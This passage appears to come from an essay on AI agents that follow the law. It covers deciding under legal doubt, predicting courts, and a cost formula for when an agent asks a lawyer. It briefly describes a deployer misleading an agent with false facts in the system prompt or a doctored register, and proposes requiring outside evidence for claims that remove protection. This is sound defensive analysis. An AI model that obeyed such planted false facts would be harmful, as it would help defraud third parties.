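All these aids depend on facts that a user or deployer may control. The German firm could write in the system prompt that the river's fund is in Salt Lake City, or that a court has dissolved the DAO. It could also connect the agent to a doctored copy of a register. Even perfect reasoning from this false information would give the wrong answer. The agent should accept an unverified claim that adds protection, but require evidence from a source outside the deployer's control for a claim that removes it. A digitally signed extract from the official register would be enough to prove a dissolution.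 This makes the agent slower to stop protecting companies that have closed, which does little harm under a prohibition on fraud.

### Acting under doubt

Some doubt will remain whatever tools the agent has. There is no agreed standard for how careful it must be. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists the standard of care for AI agents among the main themes that more than forty scholars discussed. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a law-following agent sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. They also expect agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases.

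An AI agent could predict what a court would decide. It would then be deferring to an institution with authority over the question, but judges do not always follow the formal law. GPT-5 always gave the legally correct answer in the car accident case, so it would have predicted the judges' decisions correctly only 52 percent of the time. Posner explained in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that models learn the "official story" in published opinions and not the motives and pressures behind them. Predicting the decisions of a country's highest court might be more accurate than predicting those of one judge under time pressure. But for many DAOs and rivers there are few rulings to base a prediction on, and the agent would still have to decide how to act on a 60 percent chance that a river is a person.

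An agent that treats doubtful cases as protected doesn't need to make the forecast. For a $9,000 false invoice, the earlier comparison favoured honesty even if the victim was very unlikely to deserve protection. This default also gives the agent no reason to look for doubts about whether its victims are protected. It has a serious downside when protecting one party harms another, as in an electricity shortage.

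The agent could also ask a human. If 2 percent of 10,000 monthly invoices raised a doubtful case and a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each, the firm would pay $10,000 a month for 50 hours of work at $200 an hour. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when it matters, but warn that frequent questions are also a burden. The person who answers should not gain from the sale, since the London employee might just say that the river has no rights.

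Let q be the cost of asking, including the delay. As in the earlier comparison, p is the chance that x deserves protection, L the loss from wrongly leaving it out and c the cost of wrongly protecting it. If the human's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

min(pL, (1 − p)c) > q.

The left side is the expected cost of the agent's better option if it decides alone. For the invoice, that can never exceed the $10 cost of extra checks, while the lawyer's 15 minutes cost $50, so the agent should be honest without asking. In a shortage where either mistake would cost $50,000 and p is 0.4, the expected cost is $20,000, so asking the lawyer is well worth $50. But a power grid may need a decision within seconds, before a lawyer could reply, so the designer or a public authority has to set the order of priority for such cases in advance.
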